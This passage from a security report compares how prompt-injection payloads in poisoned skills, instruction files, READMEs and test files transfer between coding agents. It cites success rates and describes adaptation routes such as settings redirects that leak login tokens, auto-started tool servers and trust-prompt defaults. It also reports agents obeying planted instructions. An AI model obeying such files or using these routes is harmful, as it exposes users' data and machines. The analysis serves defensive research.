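If a transferred skill succeeded 80% of the time on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, its retained gain would be negative, because simply recommending the package succeeds 87.5% of the time. But a transferred skill that succeeded only 30% of the time on Phi-4-mini would retain 78% of the possible gain. High success rates within the Qwen family are therefore weak evidence that the optimised wording transfers, although they show that an attacker can expect to succeed on all three models.

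The measurements are also coarse, since the percentages for the Qwen models are consistent with about 30 test prompts each, and a single prompt would change a rate by about three points. Liu and colleagues let the optimiser name the package openly because they wanted an upper bound on vulnerability. A stealthier skill might transfer less well. They conclude that using a variety of models would not be enough to stop such attacks, which is plausible, but their five models come from only three families and include no closed commercial model.

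### Attacks written by Claude Code and by Codex

Models often write these payloads, and a model may be most easily misled by text from its own family. If shared training explains transfer, the same wording should mislead two models with nearly the same training. Ning and colleagues provide some evidence, although they mainly wanted to know whether their benchmark depended on which agent designed the attacks. They had Claude Code and Codex each write poisoned skills, then tested both sets on both agents. Some attacks had a fixed payload. In others, which they call self-mutating, the first task rewrites the skill and the harm occurs when a later task uses it.

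| Attack type | Written by | Success on Codex with GPT-5.4 | Success on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed payload | Codex with GPT-5.4 | 56.8% | 38.2% |
| Fixed payload | Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 61.8% | 33.2% |
| Self-mutating | Codex with GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 25.2% |
| Self-mutating | Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 55.0% | 40.3% |

With fixed payloads, Codex and Claude Code were each slightly less vulnerable to attacks they had written themselves than to attacks written by the other, the opposite of what one would expect if models were especially vulnerable to their own family's writing. Both agents' attacks had the same average success rate of 47.5%. The five-point differences may well be chance, since Ning and colleagues reran the design on only 30% of the fixed-payload benchmark, or roughly 200 attacks. The choice of victim mattered much more. Codex was more vulnerable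 than Claude Code by 18.6 points to attacks written by Codex, and by 28.6 points to those written by Claude Code.

The self-mutating attacks gave a clearer result, with those written by Claude Code doing better on both victims, by 10.6 points on Codex and 15.1 on Claude Code. These attacks are harder to construct because the change to the skill has to survive until the later task and then cause harm there. Ning and colleagues attribute the difference to Claude Code being the stronger designer, which fits its advantage on both victims.

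Both authors followed the same written procedure for producing payloads that fit a skill's normal workflow, and both could check drafts with the same detector. This may have made their attacks more alike than those of two unrelated attackers. But neither had any contact with the victims while writing, so their success can't come from tuning to a particular model. The fixed-payload rates are well below those for the same two victims in the benchmark's main results, and the paper doesn't explain why.

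### Attacks that beat resistant models transfer furthest

The widest comparison of models comes from a competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran it with several AI developers and government institutes in Britain and the United States. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Participants had to plant text that made an agent take a harmful action without revealing the action in its final answer. They could see the preceding conversation and knew which action they had to cause, which is more than a real attacker would normally know.

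Dziemian and colleagues then selected 2,679 of the successful attacks and ran each one once on all 13 models and two others. Transfer was uneven. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the more vulnerable models, never succeeded on Opus 4.5 and succeeded 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models. Gray Swan published 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed on every closed model.

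Dziemian and colleagues infer that attacks on resistant models exploit a more fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions, while attacks on vulnerable ones use simpler tricks. A more ordinary possibility is that attacks differ mainly in strength and models in resistance. An attack strong enough to beat Opus 4.5 would then usually beat weaker models too, and attacks that beat only Qwen would include many weak ones. Scenario difficulty may also contribute. Participants beat Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios in the competition's two main rounds, and if these were the easiest ones, attacks on them would do well against any model.

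Shared training data alone also doesn't easily explain why attacks transfer better in one direction than the other, because similarity between two models should help attacks equally in both directions. Attacks that had beaten Sonnet 4.5 were the only ones from another model to succeed more than 10% of the time on Opus 4.5, which might be because the two models are from the same family. But Sonnet 4.5 was also among the most resistant models in the competition, so the strength of the attacks that beat it could explain the result equally well.

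An attack that worked once doesn't always work again on the same model, so transfer rates should be compared with repeat rates. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the attacks succeeded when repeated on their original target. A 44% success rate on another model may therefore be close to what the same attack would achieve on its original target. Including these repeats also inflates each model's overall rate. About 67 of the 2,679 attacks (2.5%) succeeded against Opus 4.5, and at least 22 of those had succeeded against it before.

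Participants could also reuse an approach that had worked on one model against the next. Some attacks in the collection may therefore have already been tried on several models, which would make transfer look easier than it is for a payload written for only one model.

The matrix combines coding with other kinds of work, and only 15 of the 41 scenarios involved coding agents. In the competition itself, attacks succeeded least often in coding scenarios, at 2.5% of attempts, compared with 4.8% for agents using other tools. Dziemian and colleagues suspect this is because they built the coding scenarios from real transcripts, which may resemble safety training material. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Gray Swan has held further rounds since, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so the figures for individual models are more likely to be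 out of date than the general pattern.

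## How well does the same malicious file work across different agents?

In September 2025, AIShellJack tested its 314 payloads on two AI code editors, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, and showed that the same set of malicious rules files could work on both. Both editors have since moved to newer models, so the paper's success rates are mainly of historical interest. Experiments from 2026 cover more agents, and a few change the harness while keeping the model fixed.

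### One set of poisoned skills on eight agents

Ning and colleagues ran the same poisoned skills on eight agent configurations. Their benchmark has 879 attacks on 71 skills. The payload is fixed in 687 of the attacks, and the other 192 are self-mutating, so they cause harm only in a later task. Each attack comes with its own container, a task for the agent and a short program that checks whether the intended harm occurred, so every agent faces the same test. They put fixed payloads only in files that agents had opened or executed in at least 30% of earlier, harmless runs of the same task, so that an agent was likely to find them.

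In the table, the refusal rate is the share of runs in which the agent explicitly declined to do what the payload asked.

| Agent configuration | Fixed payload: ASR | Conditional ASR | Refusal rate | Self-mutating: ASR | Conditional ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 90.7% | 2.8% | 69.3% | 77.4% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 85.6% | 4.6% | 65.6% | 72.7% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash | 63.8% | 81.7% | 0.6% | 45.8% | 61.4% |
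| OpenCode, Qwen-3.6 27B | 53.9% | 68.4% | 5.8% | 51.6% | 65.0% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 62.6% | 25.3% | 51.6% | 70.2% |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.2 | 52.0% | 62.9% | 3.2% | 42.4% | 58.8% |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | 48.8% | 62.0% | 20.0% | 32.8% | 58.0% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 27.4% | 41.3% | 37.8% | 9.4% | 41.5% |

No configuration was safe, but fixed payloads succeeded three times as often in the most vulnerable configuration as in the least vulnerable. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and OpenCode with GLM-5.2 were about equally vulnerable to fixed payloads, but Sonnet explicitly refused in a quarter of runs and GLM almost never did.

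These rates only set limits on how often the same file works on two agents, because half of the attacks could succeed on each agent without being the same half. Only 13.7% of the fixed-payload attacks failed on Codex with GPT-5.4, while 52.4% succeeded on Sonnet 4.6. Even if every attack that failed on GPT-5.4 succeeded on Sonnet, 38.7% of the attacks must have succeeded on both. At least 74% of the attacks that worked on Sonnet therefore also worked on GPT-5.4, and the same calculation gives at least half for Opus 4.7. At most 61% of the attacks that worked on GPT-5.4 can have worked on Sonnet, and at most 32% on Opus. An attacker who tests a skill only on Codex would learn little about whether it works on Claude Code with Opus.

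### Scripts transfer more evenly than prose

Ning and colleagues also broke down the fixed-payload results for six of the configurations by payload location. Script attacks put malicious code in a script the skill already had, or in a new one that it imports. Document attacks start from the skill's written instructions. The last two columns show document attacks in which the original document sends the agent to a new file containing either more prose or a script.

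| Agent configuration | All script attacks | All document attacks | New prose file | New script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0% | 46.9% | 33.6% | 70.8% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 69.6% | 20.8% | 6.7% | 46.4% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 88.7% | 93.3% | 94.0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 71.7% | 82.9% | 87.9% | 94.0% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash | 78.3% | 59.7% | 47.7% | 76.2% |
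| OpenCode, Qwen-3.6 27B | 66.3% | 51.9% | 55.7% | 69.6% |

Success rates vary by 22 percentage points across the six configurations for script attacks and by 68 for document attacks. This is probably because agents often run a skill's scripts without inspecting them, and code behaves the same way whichever model starts it. A prose payload, however, has to get the model to carry out the harmful step itself.

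The last two columns support this explanation. In both cases the agent has to follow a written pointer to an unfamiliar file. On Opus 4.7, the success rate rises from 6.7% when the file contains prose to 46.4% when it contains code, and on Sonnet 4.6 it rises from 33.6% to 70.8%. It hardly changes on GPT-5.4, which nearly always followed the prose too.

Ning and colleagues also conclude that scripts succeed substantially more often than documents. This is true of the Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode configurations, but documents did better on Codex, by 18 points with GPT-5.4 and 11 with GPT-5.5. An attacker who wants one payload for every agent has reason to prefer a script, but one targeting only Codex users does not. The paper doesn't explain why scripts failed almost 30% of the time on Codex, but Codex may have written its own code for some tasks instead of using the skill's script.

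The script rates are also less precise than the document rates. The percentages are consistent with 92 script attacks and 595 document attacks, so each script rate has a margin of error of up to about ten points, and the differences between the four lowest could easily be chance. Because most of the attacks are in documents, the overall rates mainly reflect how each agent responds to prose.

The difference between agents also depends on the attacker's goal. Attacks meant to falsify the work that the agent delivered to the user succeeded 72.3% of the time on both Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Attacks meant to send private data to an outside server succeeded 31.4% of the time on Sonnet 4.6 and 82.4% on GPT-5.4. Each figure comes from only about 50 attacks, but a 51-point gap is too large to be noise. Ning and colleagues suggest that agents notice an obvious data transfer more easily than other harms.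 If so, tests that use only data theft will exaggerate how much safer the more cautious agents are.

### The same model in two harnesses

Most of the configurations above differ in both model and harness. To separate their effects, Ning and colleagues also ran Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 in OpenCode. The engagement rates in the table were calculated for this report, not taken from the paper. As before, they are ASR divided by conditional ASR, which assumes that no attack succeeds without engagement.

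| Model and harness | Fixed payload: ASR | Engagement | Conditional ASR | Self-mutating: ASR | Engagement | Conditional ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 27.4% | 66% | 41.3% | 9.4% | 23% | 41.5% |
| Opus 4.7, OpenCode | 35.1% | 87% | 40.5% | 39.5% | 74% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 86.3% | 95% | 90.7% | 69.3% | 90% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5.4, OpenCode | 76.1% | 89% | 85.6% | 50.0% | 74% | 67.2% |

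With fixed payloads, engagement accounts for the whole difference between the two Opus ASRs (see the opening section). The refusal data is consistent with this. Opus had a lower ASR in Claude Code even though it explicitly refused less often there, in 37.8% of runs compared with 57.4% in OpenCode. If no run counts as both a refusal and a success, about 35% of the Claude Code attacks failed without an explicit refusal, compared with about 8% in OpenCode.

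GPT-5.4 engaged with the poisoned file less often in OpenCode than in Codex, and complied less often once it had engaged. The two changes contribute about equally to the fall in ASR for both kinds of attack. Ning and colleagues conclude that the Codex harness amplifies attack success. *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support: in its tests of GPT-5.4 on repositories containing malicious code, attacks also succeeded more often in Codex than in OpenCode. Neither experiment identifies which feature of Codex is responsible.

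The largest harness effect is in the self-mutating attacks on Opus, which succeeded four times as often in OpenCode as in Claude Code. Ning and colleagues take this as a sign that a secure harness partly protects Claude Code. The engagement rates suggest a less reassuring reading, because most of the difference comes from Claude Code engaging with the poisoned file in only about 23% of runs. That estimate assumes every success came from an engaged run, which is slightly wrong, since 9.4% of 192 attacks is 18 successes and 18 is not 41.5% of any whole number of engaged runs. Seventeen successes in 41 engaged runs would fit, plus one success where the judge saw no engagement, which would put engagement at 21% and leave the argument unchanged.

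Refusals can't explain most of the low engagement either, because Opus refused in only 14.1% of these Claude Code runs. In 74.0% of the runs, neither the attack nor the user's task succeeded. The user's task succeeded in about 19% of runs, compared with 25% to 45% for the five other configurations the paper analysed this way, even though Opus had the highest success rate on ordinary tasks with clean skills. Claude Code with Opus may therefore have avoided many of the attacks because it made little progress on the task or did it without the skill. A security feature could have caused this, but the published results don't show that one did.

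The five models tested in OpenCode allow a rough comparison between the effects of model and harness. With fixed payloads, the model clearly mattered more. The five models range from 35.1% to 76.1%, a spread of 41 points, while changing the harness moved Opus by 8 points and GPT-5.4 by 10. With self-mutating attacks, the five models are within 19 points of one another, but changing the harness moved GPT-5.4 by 19 points and Opus by 30. The harness plausibly matters more for these attacks because they depend on the agent running a particular script in one session and loading the altered skill in the next, and the harness influences both. But all 192 self-mutating attacks use only six skills and 12 pairs of tasks, so a few quirks in how a harness handles those skills could produce a large difference.

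### An instruction file tuned on one harness and moved to others

The skills in that benchmark were not tuned to any particular agent. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* instead tests attacks whose wording is refined on one agent and then used on others. The attacker adds text to an instruction file telling the agent to replace a popular Python package with one the attacker controls. In the experiments, the substitute packages worked like the originals but also printed a message, and they were available only from a local copy of the package registry.

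The paper uses two measures of success. The syntactic attack success rate measures whether the model followed the injected instructions. It is the share of tasks on which the agent imports the attacker's package, out of those on which it normally imports the genuine one. The deployable attack success rate measures whether following the instructions led to harm. It is the share of tasks on which the new code runs and triggers the planted behaviour, out of those on which the agent normally imports the genuine package and its code runs without error. The deployable rate is occasionally slightly higher than the syntactic rate because the two cover different sets of tasks.

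The experimenters tuned the text on OpenHands with Qwen3-Coder-30B, then moved it to five other harnesses running the same model. The averages below are calculated from the paper's results for five packages.

| Harness, all with Qwen3-Coder-30B | Syntactic rate, average | Deployable rate, average | Syntactic rate, NumPy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands (where the text was tuned) | 93.6% | 85.7% | 81.8% |
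| Pi Coding Agent | 95.8% | 77.9% | 90.6% |
| Aider | 77.8% | 59.4% | 94.6% |
| Cline | 75.2% | 66.8% | 42.7% |
| Kilo Code | 68.6% | 60.6% | 18.3% |
| OpenCode | 60.3% | 51.6% | 15.9% |

The malicious text kept most of its effect on all five new harnesses, and it did slightly better on Pi than on the harness it was tuned on. It averages 75.5% across the five on the syntactic measure, although the paper reports 71.55% for the same comparison.

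NumPy accounts for much of the variation. Without it, the averages for the five new harnesses range from 71% to 97%. The NumPy figures are also the least reliable, because the paper reports a syntactic rate for NumPy on OpenHands of 81.8% in one comparison and 24.7% in another, though it describes the model and harness as the same. If the lower figure is the right baseline, the rates on Kilo Code and OpenCode are low mostly because the payload works poorly on NumPy, and only a small part of the drop comes from moving it to another harness.

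The experimenters gave each harness the text in the form it normally loads, which was AGENTS.md for most, a policy file in Cline's rules folder, and a conventions file that Aider reads only if the user names it when starting the program. An attacker who published one unchanged file would not have achieved these rates. Because the same words were delivered in different carriers, some of these results are adapted transfer by this report's definitions. The rates mostly exclude the first of the three probabilities, the chance that the agent reads the payload, and measure the other two.

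The paper suggests that results differ between harnesses because of their system prompts and how they arrange the input, but it doesn't test these explanations separately. One possible factor is the role in which the text arrives. OpenHands puts the instruction file in the system role, which ranks highest, whereas Codex and Claude Code put it in a user message. This difference may not matter much if role labels have as little effect as Ye and colleagues found. Prompt length might also matter. The injected text made up only 1% of the roughly 13,800 tokens in an OpenHands prompt, and a longer prompt might dilute it more.

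A second comparison suggests that how far success rates fall in a new harness depends on the model. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same text had an average syntactic rate of 97.5% in OpenHands and 82.6% in OpenCode, a drop of 15 points. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, the drop between the same two harnesses was 33 points, or about 22 using the lower NumPy baseline. DeepSeek's deployable rate fell much further than its syntactic rate, from 90.1% to 49.0%. In OpenCode, DeepSeek still wrote the malicious import most of the time, but the code often failed to run or to trigger the planted behaviour.

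The paper also tested the text on commercial agents, where both the model and the harness were new. In Cursor, the average syntactic rate was 84.2% with automatic model selection and 88.2% with Composer 2.5. In Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, it was 44.2%. The experiment didn't include Sonnet in Cursor or Composer in Claude Code, so it can't show how much of this gap is due to the model.

### Obeying an instruction without causing harm

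Claude Code's lower rate also depends on where one draws the line for success. *Package Hallucination Attacks* includes a closer look at its behaviour on 87 tasks involving NumPy:

| What Claude Code did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Used the attacker's package and cited the instruction file as the reason | 22 |
| Used it without comment | 2 |
| Recognised the attack but complied anyway | 3 |
| Tried to import it, found it missing and went back to NumPy | 33 |
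| Refused because the instruction looked suspicious | 16 |
| Used NumPy and did not mention the instruction | 11 |

The attack succeeded against Claude Code on 27 of 87 tasks (31%). On another 33, Claude Code first followed the file's instruction and stopped only because the package wasn't installed, so it obeyed on 60 tasks (69%) in total. The success rate could have been more than twice as high if the attacker's package had already been on the machine, or if Claude Code had installed the missing package. Suspicion of the instruction itself clearly stopped the attack only in the 16 refusals.

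Yang and colleagues counted an attack as successful earlier, when the agent announces that it will comply. They took 471 Linux commands from a public collection of security tests and had six models each write a harmless-sounding description of every command. They put each command and description into a skill file as a required first step. They gave the same 2,826 files to Gemini CLI, running Gemini 3 Flash, and to Qwen Code, an open-source agent from Alibaba, running Qwen3-Coder-Plus.

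Gemini CLI complied in about 96% of completed runs and Qwen Code in 72% to 74%, depending on whether the automated scoring is corrected. Which model wrote the description made almost no difference on Gemini CLI. On Qwen Code, five of the six writers did about equally well, and the sixth, DeepSeek-R1, was slightly less effective. One skill presented its command as part of the setup for a Python environment. Gemini CLI responded that it would run the command because the project's guidelines required it. Qwen Code inspected the script, detected that it read a sensitive system file, and left the script out.

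An independent check found that the malicious command had executed in only one of the 5,629 runs. Yang and colleagues attribute this to their setup, which stopped each agent after 120 seconds and used a restrictive sandbox. The explanation is reasonable, but it means the rates measure willingness to run the command and provide almost no evidence about harm. The user also asked both agents to review the repository's files for available skills, so the study probably overestimates how often an agent would find such a file on its own.

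Scoring stated intentions is difficult as well. Three language models judged every transcript, and their estimates for Qwen Code were 22%, 72% and 95%. Qwen Code often mentioned the required step, then moved on to the programming task without clearly committing to it. A human check of a sample found a rate of 70.9%, with a margin of about five points, so the majority verdict seems sound, though any single judge could have been far off.

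The gap between the two agents was widest for commands that send data out of the machine. Gemini CLI complied with 95.5% of these and Qwen Code with 38.5%. Ning and colleagues also found a low rate for a different Qwen model in OpenCode, where data theft succeeded 17.6% of the time, compared with 53.9% for all fixed payloads. Since the harnesses were different, the lower rates may come from the Qwen models, but two results are not enough to establish this.

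### What the user asks the agent to do

Zhu and colleagues varied the user's request, whereas the studies so far mostly treat vulnerability as a property of the agent and the malicious file. They put malicious code into 20 real open-source projects, either in a file that controls installation or in a test file. The code tried to send a planted secret to a mock server inside the container. Codex with GPT-5.4 worked on each project 96 times, with different tasks, phrasings, and skills or rules.

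The attack succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the user asked Codex to run the project's tests. The rate was 24.9% for installing the project, 14.8% for adding a feature, and 8.6% for fixing a bug. This fivefold range within a single agent configuration is larger than the range between the most and least vulnerable configurations in the fixed-payload skill benchmark.

The installation task used a different poisoned file from the other three tasks, so the difference between installing and testing combines the effects of the task and the file. But the other three tasks all used poisoned test files, and they had both the highest and the lowest rates. They probably differ mainly in how directly the task leads the agent to run the file. An agent asked to run the tests will do so immediately, whereas one fixing a bug may run only the tests closest to its change, or none.

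Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment, without added skills or rules, on Codex with GPT-5.5, OpenCode with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. Attacks succeeded most often on Codex and least often on Claude Code, but running the tests was the most dangerous task on every configuration. It was also the task on which agents warned the user least often. An attacker can therefore expect a poisoned test file to be a relatively good choice whichever of these agents the victim uses.

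Reading and running have to be counted together because an attack can succeed without the agent reading the file. Elsewhere in the analysis, agents on the testing task read the poisoned file in 72.3% of runs, and the attack succeeded in 51.3% of those, or 37.1% of all runs. The overall success rate was 44.7%, so the remaining 7.6 points must come from runs in which the agent never read the file. In those runs, the test program presumably loaded it automatically. The same calculation for installation leaves 6.8 points. The engagement rates for skills above avoid most of this problem because Ning and colleagues counted running a script as engagement.

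The phrasing of the request had a smaller effect. Very short, vague requests lowered the odds of a successful attack by about 29%. Zhu and colleagues give two incompatible explanations for this. They first suggest that the agent explores the project more thoroughly and finds the poisoned file, and later that it does less work and never reaches the file. Their example supports the second. In one project, Codex made 52 tool calls after a normal request and ran the poisoned tests, but after a terse request it made 37 and stopped before reaching them.

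### Why the rates can't be combined

Gemini CLI with Gemini 3 Flash appears in two of these studies, with a success rate of 63.8% in one and about 96% in the other. The gap may come from the studies' methods rather than the agent's behavior. Ning and colleagues checked whether harm had occurred, while Yang and colleagues counted an announcement as success. The attacks, tasks and time limits also differed. A ranking of agents that took one figure from each study would mostly reflect these differences in method.

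Filtering may also bias the comparison between agents, though less visibly. Before finalising their benchmark, Ning and colleagues ran every candidate attack on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and on Codex with GPT-5.4. A reviewing agent used the records of those runs to discard 30% of the candidates as faulty. The most common reason for rejection, in 47% of cases, was a weak cover story. An attack with a weak story is hard to distinguish from a sound attack that both configurations happened to resist, so the published attack success rates for these two may be too high compared with the other six.

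The filter might also explain why fixed-payload attacks on Claude Code did worse in the test of different attack writers than in the main benchmark. The paper doesn't state whether that test used the filter. If it didn't, and the extra 30% of attacks all failed, the main results would imply success rates of 60.4% on Codex and 36.7% on Claude Code, close to the measured 61.8% and 33.2%.

Most of the results also come from a single run of each attack on each configuration. Over hundreds of attacks, chance differences between runs largely cancel out, but many attacks can still be variations on only a few ideas. Ning and colleagues criticize PoisonedSkills, an April 2026 benchmark of poisoned skill documentation, on these grounds because it produced its 1,070 attacks by varying 81 originals. The same criticism applies to some extent to their own self-mutating attacks, which all rewrite the skill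 by the same mechanism.

The choice of tasks can matter as much as the choice of agent. PackHallu, the tuned instruction-file attack, had an average syntactic rate of 79.3% on short programming exercises but only 18.6% when agents had to restructure existing projects. The two sets of tasks also involved different packages, and the harder set had only 43 tasks. Even so, the high rates on short exercises may overstate the risk to real users, who often work on existing projects.

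Permission settings were more uniform across the studies, but not every user works with the same settings. Yang and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, and the PackHallu experiments all let agents act without asking for confirmation. Their results apply best to unattended work and can't show which attacks a person would have stopped at an approval prompt.

The models tested are from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and vendors have released newer ones since. The existing results don't show whether the rates for newer models will be higher or lower. Within OpenHands, more capable models tended to follow the malicious instruction file more often. In the skill benchmark, by contrast, GPT-5.5 was slightly less vulnerable than GPT-5.4, and Opus 4.7 was much less vulnerable than Sonnet 4.6. Harness updates can also change the results. The PackHallu experiments used Claude Code 2.1.141, which did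 not yet read AGENTS.md by default, so the malicious text had to go in CLAUDE.md.

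## When does a payload fail on another agent, and how do attackers adapt it?

Any of the three probabilities can fall to nearly zero when a payload moves to another agent. The agent may never load the file, its model may ignore or refuse the instruction, or the requested action may be unavailable or blocked. The cause determines how much work it takes to adapt the payload. Renaming a file takes seconds, but a payload built around one product's settings may need to be redesigned for another.

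### Files that the second agent never loads

A payload in CLAUDE.md normally doesn't reach Codex, which reads AGENTS.md instead. This difference in file names is the easiest obstacle to remove, since the attacker can add a copy named AGENTS.md.

Folder trust is harder to get around because it depends on what the victim has done before. Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in trusted folders, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*. In other folders, it also ignores the project's settings, hooks and rules (Daniel Vaughan, 2026). Claude Code trusts a folder if the user has ever trusted a folder above it, according to Backslash Security. If a developer has trusted their projects folder in Claude Code, a malicious repository cloned into it passes that check without a prompt, but Codex may still treat the repository as untrusted.

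Trust checks mainly protect people opening a folder for the first time. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all keep trusting a folder after its contents change, so a payload that arrives in a later commit faces no new check. Even the first check stops a payload only if the user declines. The security company Adversa AI found that the trust prompts in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and the command-line versions of Cursor and Copilot all default to yes, according to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026).

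### Instructions that the model ignores or refuses

Once the text is in the prompt, its wording affects whether the agent follows it. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted malicious steps into 500 README files and had agents running Claude, GPT and Gemini models follow the setup instructions. Direct commands worked about 84% of the time, but agents sometimes skipped steps phrased as suggestions.

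But making a failing payload more forceful won't necessarily make it work. In *CARI*, the attacks that lost most of their effect on Codex were those with explicit security-sensitive commands or paths. This is compatible with the previous finding, since an instruction can be compulsory and still look harmless.

### Actions that are unavailable or blocked

Some payloads depend on something that exists in only one product. For example, changing Codex's settings file has no effect on Claude Code, which keeps its settings elsewhere. Products can also protect equivalent settings differently. A project's settings file can change where Claude Code sends its requests, but Codex ignores such an address in a project's settings, according to Daniel Vaughan. The same attack would therefore fail in a Codex project even if the model complied fully.

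Datadog Security Labs needed different routes to run code from a malicious project in Codex and Claude Code. Codex lets a project define a local MCP server, a helper program that starts as soon as the user opens the project. The model has no chance to refuse, because the code runs before the model does anything. The route for Claude Code relied on the agent calling the repository's git program.

A payload may also need a program or package that the second machine lacks, which often stopped Claude Code in the PackHallu experiments.

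A payload that avoids product-specific features can work unchanged on another agent. In July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute added a note to the README of a Python library, recommending a script as a routine security check. The script launched a hidden malicious program. They wrote the attack for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, and it also worked without changes on Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, according to The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked* (2026).

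All three factors helped this attack. A README doesn't trigger a trust prompt, the user had asked for a security test, and the agent only needed to be able to run a script. Both agents were in modes that let a classifier approve commands, so a user who reviewed each command might have stopped the attack. This proof of concept shows that verbatim transfer between these configurations is possible, but not how often it succeeds.

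### A planted file for Codex and a new one for Claude Code

In October 2026, Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents, described an attack on one of its customers in *Markdown Is the New Executable*. The company said its software caught a coding agent trying to install function-color, a malicious package on npm, the public library of JavaScript code. The instruction came from an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, where the agent had started its session.

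Forever's researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, could not determine how the file got there, but they demonstrated one possible route: a web page that saves it without a click. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) notes that Chrome, Edge and Firefox allow this by default and show only a notification, while Brave asks the user first.

The planted file, aimed at Codex, was a 13 KB document in the style of engineering guidelines, with the malicious section near the end. When the researchers opened Codex in the folder and gave it any task, it first added a tool server to its own settings. The command behind that server installed the package. These settings apply to the whole machine, so later Codex sessions would start the same server in any folder. The document's length and dull tone seem to matter, since a short request to install a package was refused.

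*Forever* reports that Codex ran the malware in more than 90% of attempts, though most of these attempts used a harmless stand-in that opens a calculator. The researchers ran the real package only once, in an isolated virtual machine.

Weizman and Samet wrote their own CLAUDE.md to test whether the problem went beyond Codex. They found Claude Code much harder to fool, and the attack that worked had a different aim. Their file presented a settings change as the company's internal gateway, but the change sends Claude Code's requests, including the user's login token, to a server the attacker controls. With a captured token, the researchers took over the account without running any code. The server can also pose as the model the next time Claude Code starts in that folder and return commands for it to run.

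| Forever's own tests | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| File | AGENTS.md from the customer's machine | CLAUDE.md written by the researchers |
| Change to settings | Adds a tool server | Sends requests to another server |
| Harm | Installs a malicious package | Exposes the login token |
| Reported success | Over 90% | About 50% |

Press accounts disagree about what the 50% figure covers. Help Net Security and David apply it to the redirected requests and the leaked token, while Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) and Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* also include running the attacker's commands. The narrower reading is more likely because Help Net Security separately reports that code ran within the same session in about a fifth of tests.

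The file name, wording, aim and test for success all changed along with the agent, so the gap between 90% and 50% doesn't measure transfer. The Claude Code attack is better described as a new attack than as an adaptation of the first, since it has different steps and causes a different harm.

The two attacks exploit the same weakness. Both agents treated a stranger's file as guidance for the folder, then changed settings that control their later behaviour. The attacks worked on products from two companies, so the weakness isn't limited to one company. This result is weaker evidence for Forever's claim that any coding agent can fall victim.

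The evidence against verbatim transfer is less direct. The researchers needed a different design for Claude Code, which suggests that the original file would have worked poorly there. The file name would not necessarily have stopped the attack, since current versions of Claude Code can read AGENTS.md. But even if Claude Code had obeyed every line, it would have changed only Codex's settings. That could still cause harm on a machine with both agents installed, because the next Codex session would start the attacker's server.

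The original file also used a macOS program to launch the installation, so that step would fail on Windows or Linux whichever agent was running. But according to David, the campaign behind function-color delivers malware to Windows systems, so a successful installation on a Mac might have done little damage. npm has since removed the malicious package, so the unchanged file can no longer install it through any agent.

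Nobody has independently checked Forever's success rates, and *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the company's report also advertises its product. Forever's exposure figures need similar caution. About half of its customers run an agent in Downloads at least sometimes, and Clubic reports more than 1,300 Claude Code starts there. But if Forever counts a whole company as one customer, the share of sessions at risk could be far below half.

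### What vendors treat as a flaw

Weizman and Samet argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as intended. This is Forever's opinion, and Help Net Security's account includes no statement from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The vendors' responses to related reports are mostly consistent with it. Anthropic rated a Backslash Security report about a similar redirect "Informative". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all closed Mindgard's reports about lasting folder trust. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes flaws that Forever also reported in the browsers built into several coding tools. Anthropic and Microsoft declined those reports because the user is asked to trust the project folder first, and OpenAI had not replied by late October. Weizman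 objects that everyone clicks "Trust" because the tools are unusable otherwise.

Anthropic patches some routes through project files. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, found that a malicious repository's settings could make Claude Code run commands and leak API keys, and they worked with Anthropic's security team after reporting it. The Hacker News counts three such patches in six months. A patch can force an attacker to find another setting or file, but attackers can still use project text to direct the agent.

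### A dependency that recognises Codex

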